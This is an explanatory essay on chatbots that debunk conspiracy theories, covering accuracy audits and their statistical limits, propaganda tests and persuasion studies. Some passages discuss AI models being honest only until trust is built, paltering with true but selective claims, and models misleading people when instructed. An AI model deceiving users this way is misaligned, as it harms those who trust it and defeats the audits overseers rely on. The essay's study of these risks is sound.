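# Whether a record of accurate persuasion makes an AI system safer or more dangerous

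## The debunking chatbots and the question they raise

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write replies to what a person types. ChatGPT and its competitors run on such models. Before the user's first message, the model usually receives a system prompt, standing instructions in ordinary language that set its task and manner. The user normally never sees this prompt. The deployer is the company or body that sets those instructions and offers the model to users. It may not be the firm that trained the model. For example, a university laboratory can pay OpenAI for access to a model, write its own system prompt and offer the resulting chatbot to the public.

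Since 2024, psychologists have used chatbots to talk people out of conspiracy theories, which attribute events to secret, malevolent plots by powerful people. The chatbots were good at it, and fact-checkers found that nearly everything they examined in the conversations was true. Such a check is an accuracy audit. A system's record is its history of accurate statements, whether people know of it from audits or from their own use.

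Two arguments about AI persuasion start from the same experiment. Some people take a record of accurate persuasion as a sign that the persuasive power behind it is benign. Others reply that such a record earns trust, which a deceptive model or a deployer with new aims could later use to mislead people.

### The 2024 experiment

Psychologists had mostly explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they meet, such as a wish for certainty or for control over one's surroundings. If so, facts should do little to change them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 13 September 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand proposed instead that perhaps believers had never met counterevidence that addressed what had convinced them. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the person arguing with them, and two people may believe the same theory for different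 reasons. A language model might overcome both problems, which a leaflet cannot, because it has wide knowledge and can reply to what someone has just written.

American adults recruited online described in their own words a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's most advanced model, condensed each answer into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis excluded people who rated the sentence below 50 or did not describe an actual conspiracy theory. Of the remaining participants, 60% were randomly assigned to a conversation about their theory and 40% to a control chat about the American medical system, firefighters, or the merits of cats and dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations lasted three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants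 then rated the same sentence again.

In the debunking conversations, the model argued against a conspiracy theory. Its short system prompt told it to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing" the theory, supplied the participant's rating, and instructed it to use simple language and argue from the participant's own reasoning. The participant's written case for the theory followed as the opening message. The prompt did not require accuracy, but a professional fact-checker later rated nearly all of a sample of the model's claims true. That accuracy must therefore have come from the model's training and the subject matter.

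In the first of two studies, belief fell by 21.4% among people who argued with the model and by 1.0% among the controls, a difference of 16.8 points on the 100-point scale. The second study reworded the opening question and blocked pasting, so that participants could not have a chatbot write their answers. Belief then fell by 19.4% and 2.9%, a difference of 12.3 points. The figure of "about 20%" comes from these results. Average belief in the first study started at around 84, and a fall of a fifth leaves it in the mid-60s, so the typical participant still leaned towards believing the theory. But 27.4% of the people who had argued with the model ended below the midpoint, against 2.4% of the controls.

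These are large effects for the field. The two studies found effects of 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, while earlier attempts at related goals, such as inoculating people against conspiracy theories in general, averaged 0.16 across 273 estimates. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbot, because a standardised effect divides the change by the spread of starting scores, and that spread is narrow in a study that admits only people above the midpoint.

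When the team surveyed the first study's participants again after ten days and after two months, average belief in the theory had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. Almost a third of participants missed the two-month survey, which could have hidden a rise in belief, but the effect was still 12.7 points when the researchers assumed that people who missed a follow-up had returned to their original belief.

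The effect also spread to theories that the conversation had not covered. Participants in the first study rated their belief in fifteen well-known theories, from a staged moon landing to the murder of Princess Diana, before and after the conversation. Average belief in the theories not discussed dropped by 3.05 points after debunking and was still 2.46 points below its starting level two months later. Among theories that a participant had believed at the outset, the drop was 9.39 points, against 3.32 for the controls. The controls' drop is probably regression to the mean, since this comparison selects theories with high initial scores. In the second study, participants who had argued with the model became more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore or argue with its believers. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory did not change significantly.

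There is limited evidence from the second study that the model did not simply talk people out of whatever they believed. A few participants had named conspiracies that really took place, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, and their belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points. These participants were 1.2% of the sample, fewer than thirty people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, so the estimate alone is too imprecise to show much. Costello and colleagues found a significant difference of about 21 points between these participants and everyone else, but that comparison depends on the same few people.

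The pattern across the larger groups is better evidence. Belief fell 16.3 points for the theories that GPT-4 Turbo graded as most implausible, nearly a third of the total, and a non-significant 5.5 points for those one grade short of "highly plausible". Something in the exchange was sensitive to the truth, but it is unclear what. The system prompt told the model to argue against the true theories like any others, so either the model held back or its arguments failed to persuade.

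### The correction

In June 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. Journals use these notices to warn readers while they look into a problem. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening criteria in the article did not match those in the published analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers had sent *Science* a corrected analysis from the raw data and reported that its results matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello predicted in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that no finding or conclusion would change.

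Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) added the corrected files to *Data from*, the paper's public data archive, on 29 September 2026. The screened samples are now 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 have complete ratings from before and after the conversation. The figure in the 2024 abstract was 2,190. The effect is still about 20% and still present at two months. The more precise figures above come from the original article, and some of their decimals may no longer be correct. Both faults were in the handling of participants' records, and neither was large enough to change the main result.

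A reanalysis by the original team cannot show whether other researchers would find the same effect. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, though he gave no figures.

The original researchers have since tested the method on harder cases. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 American adults who held conspiratorial beliefs about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The team ran the experiments soon after each event, when investigators knew little and the chatbot had no existing rebuttals to draw on. The chatbot, which now ran on Google's Gemini models, could counter these theories too, and it told participants when the evidence was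 too thin for a conclusion.

### Two readings of the same result

In *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Bonnefon and Bago welcomed the 2024 result. The World Economic Forum had just ranked AI-amplified misinformation among the most severe risks facing the world, but here the same technology had left people better informed. In MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), Pennycook concluded more broadly that evidence matters much more than researchers had thought, so long as it addresses what a person actually believes.

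The hopeful reading assumes that the chatbots persuade people with evidence. In 83% of the 2024 conversations, the model extensively used alternative explanations backed by evidence, and it relied far less on emotional or social appeals. (GPT-4 Turbo graded its own conversations, and nobody systematically checked the grades.) *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) varied the features of the conversation across eight versions with 1,297 participants, and the effect survived most of the changes. If evidence persuades people, the argument continues, this power should favour the truth, because true claims have more and better evidence behind them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) sets out this argument before testing it. The argument predicts a truth advantage, meaning that the same persuader moves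 people further when arguing for something true than for something false. People often add a simpler argument, that a system which has told the truth thousands of times is probably truthful.

People who take the wary view can accept every fact in the record. They worry about users who have learned that a chatbot is reliable and have stopped checking what it says. The model may be honest only when honesty benefits it. Even if the model stays the same, someone may rewrite its system prompt, or the company that runs it may decide to use its audience for another purpose. In the 2024 experiment, the direction of the persuasion depended on a few words of instruction. When Costello and colleagues reversed those words in 2026, most of the models they tried raised belief in conspiracy theories instead.

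The 2024 data weakly suggest a loop in which successful persuasion raises trust in AI and that trust makes further persuasion easier. Trust in generative AI and trust in institutions were the only traits that consistently predicted a larger effect. In a supplementary sample of 101 people, trust in AI was higher after the debunking conversation than before it. However, people who trust AI differ from people who do not in many other ways, and the supplementary sample had no control group, so any pleasant conversation with a capable AI might have produced the same rise.

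Costello and colleagues, whose 2024 study supports the hopeful reading, also warned in the original article that models without suitable guardrails might talk people into false beliefs. They named as a key open question how persuasive AI is with false content compared with true content.

### Trying and succeeding

Elementary probability shows where the two readings part. The chance that an AI system deceives a given person is the chance that it tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries:

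P(deceives) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, if it tries)

"Tries" covers any attempt made through the system, whether it originates in the model or in a deployer's instructions. Experimenters can measure the two quantities on the right separately. Costello and colleagues did so in 2026, recording whether each model followed an instruction to mislead and how far people's beliefs then moved.

The hopeful reading is mostly about whether the system will try to deceive people. A long run of accurate statements is some reason to think it won't, and so to lower one's estimate of P(tries). People also check a source less when they trust it, so the wary reading is mostly about the chance that an attempt would succeed. Both readings can be right about the same record, and whether it makes the system safer overall depends on which probability changes more.

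Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 3% chance of trying to deceive a user and that an attempt would succeed 20% of the time. The risk of a successful deception is then 0.6%. If the system builds up a good record, the extra trust might raise the success rate to 30%. If the record also justifies lowering the estimated chance of an attempt to 2%, the risk is still 0.6%. Lowering the estimate to 1% would halve the risk, but lowering it only to 2.5% would raise the risk to 0.75%, even though the system looks more honest than before.

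In general, if trust multiplies the chance of success by *k*, the record lowers the risk only when it divides the chance of an attempt by more than *k*. Comparing percentage changes instead of factors makes this condition look harder to meet than it is, because a fall of only a third in the chance of an attempt cancels a 50% rise in the chance of success.

The harm trust can do is also limited, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. If an untrusted liar would already succeed half the time, trust can at most double that rate, so a record that more than halves the chance of an attempt must reduce the risk. Trust can do far more damage where people start out sceptical. If an attempt would otherwise succeed one time in fifty, trust could raise the success rate as much as fiftyfold.

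An accuracy audit changes what observers have reason to believe about a model, but not the model itself, and observers may misinterpret the results. Users' trust, however, makes them easier to mislead whether or not the observers were right. In the worst case, an honest system and a deceptive one would have produced the same record. The record then gives no reason to think the system is less likely to try to mislead users, and any trust it creates adds risk.

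The identity describes one person. A chatbot known for accuracy will probably attract more users, and the expected number of people deceived is the number of users times both probabilities. If a good record doubles the audience and raises the success rate by half, the chance of an attempt has to fall to less than a third of its old value for the expected number of people deceived to drop.

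## What a fact-checking audit measures

How much a good record should lower an estimate of P(tries) depends on how the record was produced. Auditors arrive at an accuracy figure by picking conversations, splitting them into claims and grading each claim, and their choices at each step can change the figure.

### From conversations to a percentage

Roughly 1,300 people argued with GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 experiment, too many for Costello and colleagues to check everything the model wrote. An algorithm had already grouped similar theories into fourteen clusters, the largest of which held 310 theories about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. For the audit, the researchers chose representative conversations from the eleven major clusters, which made the sample varied but not random. The sample also left out 594 theories, 29% of the total, that were too unusual to fit any cluster. The model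 probably had the least published material to draw on for those theories.

Auditors then have to decide what counts as one claim. One auditor might count "The Warren Commission investigated for ten months and concluded in 1964 that Oswald acted alone" as a single claim, and another might count it as three. If only the year were wrong, the first would record one error in one claim and the second one error in three. Splitting text into smaller claims can also add trivial truths to the total. The 2024 sample yielded 128 claims from at least eleven conversations with three replies each, or at most four claims per reply on average, although the replies often ran to hundreds of words. Either much of the text made no checkable claim or it was divided into fairly broad claims.

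A professional fact-checker hired by the researchers rated 127 of the claims true (99.2%), one misleading (0.8%) and none false. The fact-checker found no liberal or conservative bias in any of them. Only one person rated the claims, so it is unknown how often a second fact-checker would have disagreed.

Other auditors check whether the source an AI cites supports its claim. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions a paper from Washington University in St. Louis on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. The cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims, though only a small fraction of these cases involved fabrication. This test does not measure whether a claim is true, since the cited page may be wrong or may leave out a fact that the AI states correctly.

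Costello and colleagues backed up their audit with a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo made up 2.5% of its claims. In that benchmark the model was summarising a text it had been given, whereas the debunking chatbot had no web access and relied on what it had learned in training. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how often the chatbot made up claims when debunking.

The 2026 correction probably doesn't change the fact-check figures. Phelan described faults in participant screening and in the rows of the public dataset, but the fact-checker graded the model's text. Corrected screening might remove a participant whose conversation was audited. That could make the sample slightly less representative, but it would not change the accuracy of the claims that were checked.

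Readers can easily mistake the result for a measurement of everything the model wrote. *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a summary for the public from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that 99.2% of "the AI's claims" were accurate and that the AI gave "consistently accurate information".

### What 128 claims can rule out

Suppose that a model makes false claims at a rate *p* and that an auditor checks 128 claims drawn independently at random. The chance of finding no false claim is (1 − *p*)^128. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the sample leaves reasonably open:

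*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/128) ≈ 0.023

The 95% upper bound on the rate of false claims is 2.3%, or one in 43. A model with that rate would still show no false claims in such a check one time in twenty. If the misleading claim also counts as a failure, the bound rises to about 3.7%.

The true rate may be far lower than either figure. The sample rules out a model that is wrong once in ten claims, because such a model would have almost no chance of passing. But a model that is wrong once in a hundred would produce a clean sample of this size 28% of the time, so the audit barely distinguishes it from a model that is never wrong. If the unchecked conversations held as many claims on average as the checked ones, the whole experiment contained up to about 15,000 claims. At the upper bound on the error rate, more than 300 of them would have been false.

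The bound also assumes that each claim is a separate test of the model, but claims from one conversation tend to be right or wrong together. A model that has the wrong account of an event will build several statements on it. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of claims per conversation and ρ (rho) is the correlation between claims from the same conversation. Suppose the fact-checker read one conversation per cluster, so *m* is about 11.6. If we assume a fairly modest ρ of 0.1 for illustration, the 128 claims carry as much information as 62 independent ones, and the upper bound doubles to 4.7%.

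Counting whole conversations avoids guessing ρ. Assuming again that there was one conversation per cluster, none of the eleven conversations contained a false claim. Replacing 128 with 11 in the formula gives an upper bound of 24% on the share of conversations with at least one false claim. Counted this way, the single misleading claim affected one conversation in eleven, or 9%. Even these wider bounds assume a random sample, and the 2024 sample wasn't random.

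A rare falsehood that does serious harm, such as a dangerous drug dose, can matter more for safety than the average error rate. An audit that counts errors gives the wrong dose the same weight as a wrong middle name. It is also unlikely to sample the conversation containing the wrong dose, as the table shows for a system that holds a million conversations.

| Share of conversations with a serious falsehood | Expected number in a million | Chance that 11 random conversations include one | Random conversations needed for a 95% chance of including one |
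|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 10% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.1% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.1% | about 30,000 |

In the last row, a hundred people receive the dangerous claim, and an audit the size of the 2024 one would almost certainly miss it. Thirty thousand conversations with a dozen claims each would contain about 360,000 claims, more than fact-checkers could realistically grade by hand.

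### Human graders and model graders

A second language model can grade claims at that scale. It reads a claim, searches the web if it has access, and returns a rating. Researchers have already used this method to audit far more political claims than the 128 from 2024.

To show that such grades are as good as a fact-checker's, researchers have to compare the two on the same claims. Costello and colleagues made this kind of comparison only for an easier task, sorting participants' statements into conspiracy theories and other beliefs. GPT-4 Turbo had sorted the statements, and Costello sorted a random 200 by hand. The team measured agreement with AC1, a coefficient that corrects for chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree. Agreement was 0.80 for a short, simple prompt and 0.71 for a longer one with a definition and examples. It was 0.56 for a prompt that asked the model to reason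 about whether the writer believed the theory, which is a slightly different question. Agreement therefore varied considerably with the instructions, even though a grader can sort statements just by reading them. Grading a claim as true or false also requires knowing or finding out the facts, so good agreement on sorting does not establish good agreement on truth.

A grader should be judged by the share of false claims it catches, not by its overall agreement with a fact-checker. In a sample where 127 of 128 claims are true, a grader that rates every claim true agrees with the fact-checker on 127 of them but misses the only false one. To measure how many false claims a grader catches, researchers need a test set that contains many of them. If a grader catches only half of false claims and finds none in a sample of 128, the rate of false claims could still be as high as about 4.6%, compared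 with 2.3% for a grader that catches them all.

A grader can also flag true claims as false, and in a large audit these false alarms can outnumber the real errors. If 100 of 100,000 claims are false and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the true ones, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms, ten times the number of real errors. People would have to check the flagged claims, as well as a random sample of those that passed, to find out what the grader had missed.

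A model grader may also share the weaknesses of the model it grades. In a working paper described by NPR, the political persuasion researcher Morgan Wack found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. A grader that searches the same web is likely to make mistakes on the same topics, and would then confirm the chatbot's error. Human fact-checkers make mistakes too, but they can call a witness or ask for a document that is not online.

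### The audited configuration

An audit covers a specific combination of model version, system prompt, subject matter and users, called the audited configuration. The 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues used two versions of GPT-4 Turbo, one in each study. The system prompt told the model to argue against a conspiracy theory, and the users were paid American survey-takers who had passed a short writing test. The researchers wrote that they did not know whether other models would be as accurate.

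Readers can easily credit the result to the wrong product. Participants talked to GPT-4 Turbo under the researchers' own system prompt. In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summary, the chatbot is ChatGPT, which is a consumer product with instructions from OpenAI. The name "DebunkBot" is also ambiguous, because New Atlas uses it for both the 2024 chatbot and the one that discussed the attacks on Trump and Kirk. The latter ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro with new instructions and held conversations of at least five rounds. None of the 128 claims came from those later conversations.

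A model can do well on one task and poorly on another. In part of the second 2024 study, the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to write petitions opposing each participant's theory. For someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, it wrote a petition for more government transparency about aliens, which supports the theory. Crowd workers then judged the petitions. At least two people rated 404 of them, and most raters judged that the petition opposed the theory in only 49% of those cases. This was a failure to follow the task rather than a measure of factual accuracy, but the same model had written the arguments that passed the fact-check almost perfectly.

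A chatbot's answers also depend on the language of the question and on whether the user follows up. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer if the user asks them to look at the evidence again. An audit of first answers in English therefore doesn't measure the answers people get when they ask in Chinese or ask the chatbot to check again.

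An audit still provides some evidence about similar configurations. The debunking chatbot's accuracy came largely from the model's training, not the prompt, so rewording the prompt modestly would probably preserve most of it. The evidence gets weaker as the changes get larger, and telling the model to argue the opposite side is a very large change.

### The audits of August 2026

For their test of foreign propaganda, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral (roughly "did this happen?") and one worded as if the story were true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, and one question was why Ukraine had bombed it. In mid-July NewsGuard put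 all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with internet access.

NPR then graded whole answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks. An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened with an accurate reply or a challenge to the premise, accurately analysed the premise or its sources in the body, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that met none of these criteria was a complete failure, and one that met only some was "muddled", which NPR also counted as a failure. On average, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the narratives. All six rejected the premise of the monastery question.

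NPR's three-quarters can't be compared directly with the 2024 fact-checker's 99.2%, because NPR graded whole answers and the fact-checker graded single claims. An answer could pass NPR's test with a wrong detail in it, since NPR checked the main point and the central facts but not every sentence.

The NPR test was also harder for the chatbots. In the 2024 study, the system prompt called the participant's belief a conspiracy theory and instructed the model to argue against it, so the model never had to work out which side was right. Most of those theories were old. The psychologist David Rand, one of the 2024 researchers, told New Atlas that there is plenty of material debunking the classic conspiracies and that the model is good at pulling it together. The propaganda stories in the NPR test were at most a few months old, and half the questions invited the chatbot to accept them.

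Google objected that such queries are rare and do not represent normal use, and that many of the failed answers offered useful context and links. The first point is correct, so the result is not a one-in-four failure rate for everyday questions. But a random sample of everyday questions would contain very few about fresh propaganda, so auditors who want to know how chatbots handle it have to choose such questions deliberately. NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. Search engines returned a first page whose only relevant links repeated the false story more often than chatbots failed to challenge it at all. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while those of Microsoft's Bing failed on most, so AI search summaries vary widely in reliability.

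The sample is small for ranking individual chatbots. If a chatbot debunked the claims in 23 of its 30 questions, the 95% confidence interval for its debunking rate would be roughly 59% to 88%, and the uncertainty is greater than that because the questions come in pairs about the same story. Wack and NewsGuard have found similar failure rates in separate audits of some of the same chatbots, which gives some support to the overall figure.

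Comparisons over time are less reliable. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* describes a 2024 NewsGuard audit in which ten chatbots repeated false Russian narratives in about a third of their answers. That rate is not directly comparable with NPR's later figure of a quarter, because the earlier audit used nearly 600 prompts about 19 narratives linked to a Russian network, and NPR's failures include muddled answers that may not have repeated the falsehood outright. The chatbots may have improved by more than the two figures suggest, or the later questions may have been easier.

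Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims and fake content circulating online, and multiple models gave it misinformation. Some of the mistakes came before Full Fact had written about the claim and some came afterwards, so a published correction does not reliably prevent them. Full Fact gave examples of errors rather than an error rate, so its finding cannot be compared with the figures of 99.2% or three-quarters. Wack and other researchers found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. A new article is not in that data yet, so the chatbot has to find it by searching and then rely on it over the false versions.

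Audits can also go out of date when companies act on their findings. After NPR shared the failed queries, Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. Anyone who repeated the 30 questions in September would have been testing systems that had been partly repaired on those same questions.

### True claims and false impressions

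Even a perfect check of every claim would miss what a chatbot left out. Suppose a chatbot is arguing that there was no conspiracy to kill Kennedy. It can accurately report that the Warren Commission concluded in 1964 that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone, and omit that a House committee concluded in 1979 that there had probably been a conspiracy. A chatbot arguing the other way can cite the 1979 committee and omit that a National Academy of Sciences panel later rejected the sound recording the committee had relied on. A fact-checker would rate all of these statements true, but the reader's conclusion depends on which ones the chatbot includes.

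A grade of "misleading" catches some selective use of facts, but in the 2024 audit the fact-checker applied it to individual claims. The check for political bias also assessed claims one at a time, so a model that chose only the facts that favoured one party could pass both checks. To detect the omission, an auditor would need a list of what a fair answer should contain, and writing that list takes more judgement than checking a date.

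Emphasis can mislead in a similar way. When NPR and NewsGuard asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the story to a report in the magazine *Le Point* and recounted it. *Le Point* had published no such report, but pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI said in its sixth paragraph, and again at the end, that it could find no official French or Ukrainian confirmation. A claim-by-claim audit would have counted those cautions as true statements and raised the answer's score. NPR did not count such answers as debunks. Wack told NPR that a caveat is better than none, but doubted that it does much good after a reader has scrolled through several paragraphs of disinformation.

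Some of what persuades people is not a factual claim. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 Turbo encouraged critical thinking to at least a moderate degree in 99% of the debunking conversations, by its own grading. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, an early report on the Trump experiment, attributes the chatbot's success to encouraging critical thinking and caution as well as to factual rebuttals. Questions like "Who would have had to keep this secret?" can make someone doubt a true belief as well as a false one, but a fact-checker cannot rate them true or false.

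A persuader who wanted to mislead could score 100% for accuracy by choosing true statements that leave a false impression, a practice known as paltering. To detect it, auditors would have to ask people after the conversation what they believe and check those beliefs against the facts.

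## The argument that accurate persuasion is safe persuasion

People who find the debunking experiments reassuring usually believe that the chatbots were persuasive because they were accurate. If that is right, a liar could do little with the same technology. Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The chatbot persuades people by giving them facts and evidence.
2. Its facts are accurate.
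3. Accurate facts move people towards true beliefs.
4. So the chatbot's power depends on truth, and would fail in the service of falsehood.
5. So more of this power is nothing to fear.

Steps 1 to 3 describe a chatbot arguing for the truth. Step 4 is a prediction about a chatbot arguing for something false, and it doesn't follow from the first three steps. Accuracy hardly varied in the 2024 experiment, so nobody can tell from those conversations whether false claims would have worked as well.

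### Evidence and messengers

In *Just the facts*, the 2024 team varied the conversation to find out what changed people's minds. Debunking still worked when participants knew that the AI was trying to change their minds, when the researchers asked them to debate it, when its answers were concise, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when the prompt told the model to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. Their explanations are weak evidence by themselves, since people like to think that reasons moved them, but they are consistent with the failure of the version without evidence. Chatbots that argued about elections were also less persuasive when they didn't use evidence, according to Scientific American.

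A chatbot might instead persuade people because it is a machine. Someone may find it easier to back down in front of a program than in front of another person, or may assume that a program has no political side. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people. Each had a two-round chat with GPT-4o, which argued against a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100 and belief in the other claims by about 5, with no significant difference between the two groups.

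In their comments, 45% of the people who saw the expert label clearly took the expert for a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. However, many people would respect both an expert and an AI. The experiment shows that debunking works even when people don't know they are talking to a machine, but it doesn't show that the same facts would persuade them if they came from a source they distrusted.

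Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different result with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were debating an AI, and by about 13 points among people who believed they were debating a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Both groups were debating an AI with the same prompt. The researchers had predicted the opposite. People who thought their partner was human also rated them as more neutral, which seems to explain much of the difference. The analysis left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so those who remained in that group may have been more trusting than average. However, the excluded people had started with similar levels of belief.

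*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* supports the same point in politics. It reports that chatbots are less persuasive when people think they are biased. Most of the persuasive effect seems to require evidence, but the same evidence can be nearly twice as persuasive from one messenger as from another.

Some beliefs may also resist evidence no matter who presents it. A researcher named Oktar told Nautilus that information alone should not have a large effect on beliefs that tie people to their families, religions or political groups.

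### Accurate facts and true beliefs

The 2024 fact-check supports the claim that the chatbot's facts were accurate, but only for the audited configuration. Chatbots arguing about elections were less reliable. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one side before the 2024 US presidential election and around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal, that the models were told to stay respectful and fact-based. In the American experiment, three rounds of messages raised support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

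Most of the thousands of statements that Lin's team checked were accurate. But across countries and models, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Instructing the chatbots to be truthful therefore did not guarantee accuracy. A voter who talked only to the pro-Trump chatbot got worse information than one who talked only to the pro-Harris chatbot, and an average accuracy figure for both would hide the difference.

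The next step in the argument is that accurate facts lead people to true beliefs. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which people's views moved toward the evidence on policies, candidates and conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had expected people to reject facts that conflicted with their political loyalties.

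People who follow the evidence in front of them will reach the truth only if that evidence is representative. Costello and colleagues (2026) distinguish the local truth of an argument (whether each claim is true) from its global truth (whether its conclusion is true), and suggest that the two may be only weakly connected. A chatbot that palters uses true claims to argue for a false conclusion.

### The truth advantage

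The prediction that a chatbot's power would fail in the service of falsehood assumes a large truth advantage. As a formula, with both effects averaged over similar people:

truth advantage = (movement towards a true claim when arguing for it) − (movement towards a false claim when arguing for it)

Besides the larger supply of evidence for true claims, Costello and colleagues give another reason to expect the difference to be positive: people are less gullible than many assume. Strong arguments move them more than weak ones, which may partly explain why mass persuasion is so difficult. Now that language models make arguments easy to produce, their quality should matter more than the effort of making them.

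But a claim may only need to look factual to persuade. If so, false claims could be about as persuasive as true ones, or even more so, since a persuader who is free to invent evidence can make up whatever would be most convincing.

Having more evidence than an opponent helps more when the conversation is long enough for the opponent to run out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 relevant facts about a false theory, of which 80 count against it and 20 seem to support it. If each side can make 15 claims, both can use only facts, though the debunker has more to choose from. If each side can make 40, the theory's advocate runs out of facts after 20 and must stop, repeat itself or make something up. The debunker then has a clear advantage if listeners can spot inventions, but a much smaller one if they can't.

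Even a clear truth advantage would not be enough for the argument. A chatbot that moved people 12 points towards a true claim and 8 points towards a false one would have that advantage but still be good at misleading people. Step 4 holds only if the shift towards false claims is close to zero.

### Information density and its cost in accuracy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models, which tried to persuade people of positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

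Each model received one of eight prompts. Some described a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or drawing out the listener's views before arguing. The most effective prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic prompt.

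Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its information density. Across the prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models that AI companies had prepared for public use.

The researchers also made models more persuasive through post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training on a large body of text. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot produced at least twelve possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This method, called reward modelling, added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 for two of Meta's openly available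 Llama models. It added only about 0.6 points for models that companies such as OpenAI had already post-trained. Across the experiments, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims and a version with web search to grade each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the grades had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. This is good evidence that the automatic grades track human ones, but it probably overstates the agreement on typical messages, because the researchers picked messages from across the whole range of accuracy, and a wide range tends to raise the correlation.

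Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but the changes that made models clearly more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling, two Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Prompt to supply facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
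| Training the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Prompt to use made-up information, largest Llama model | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

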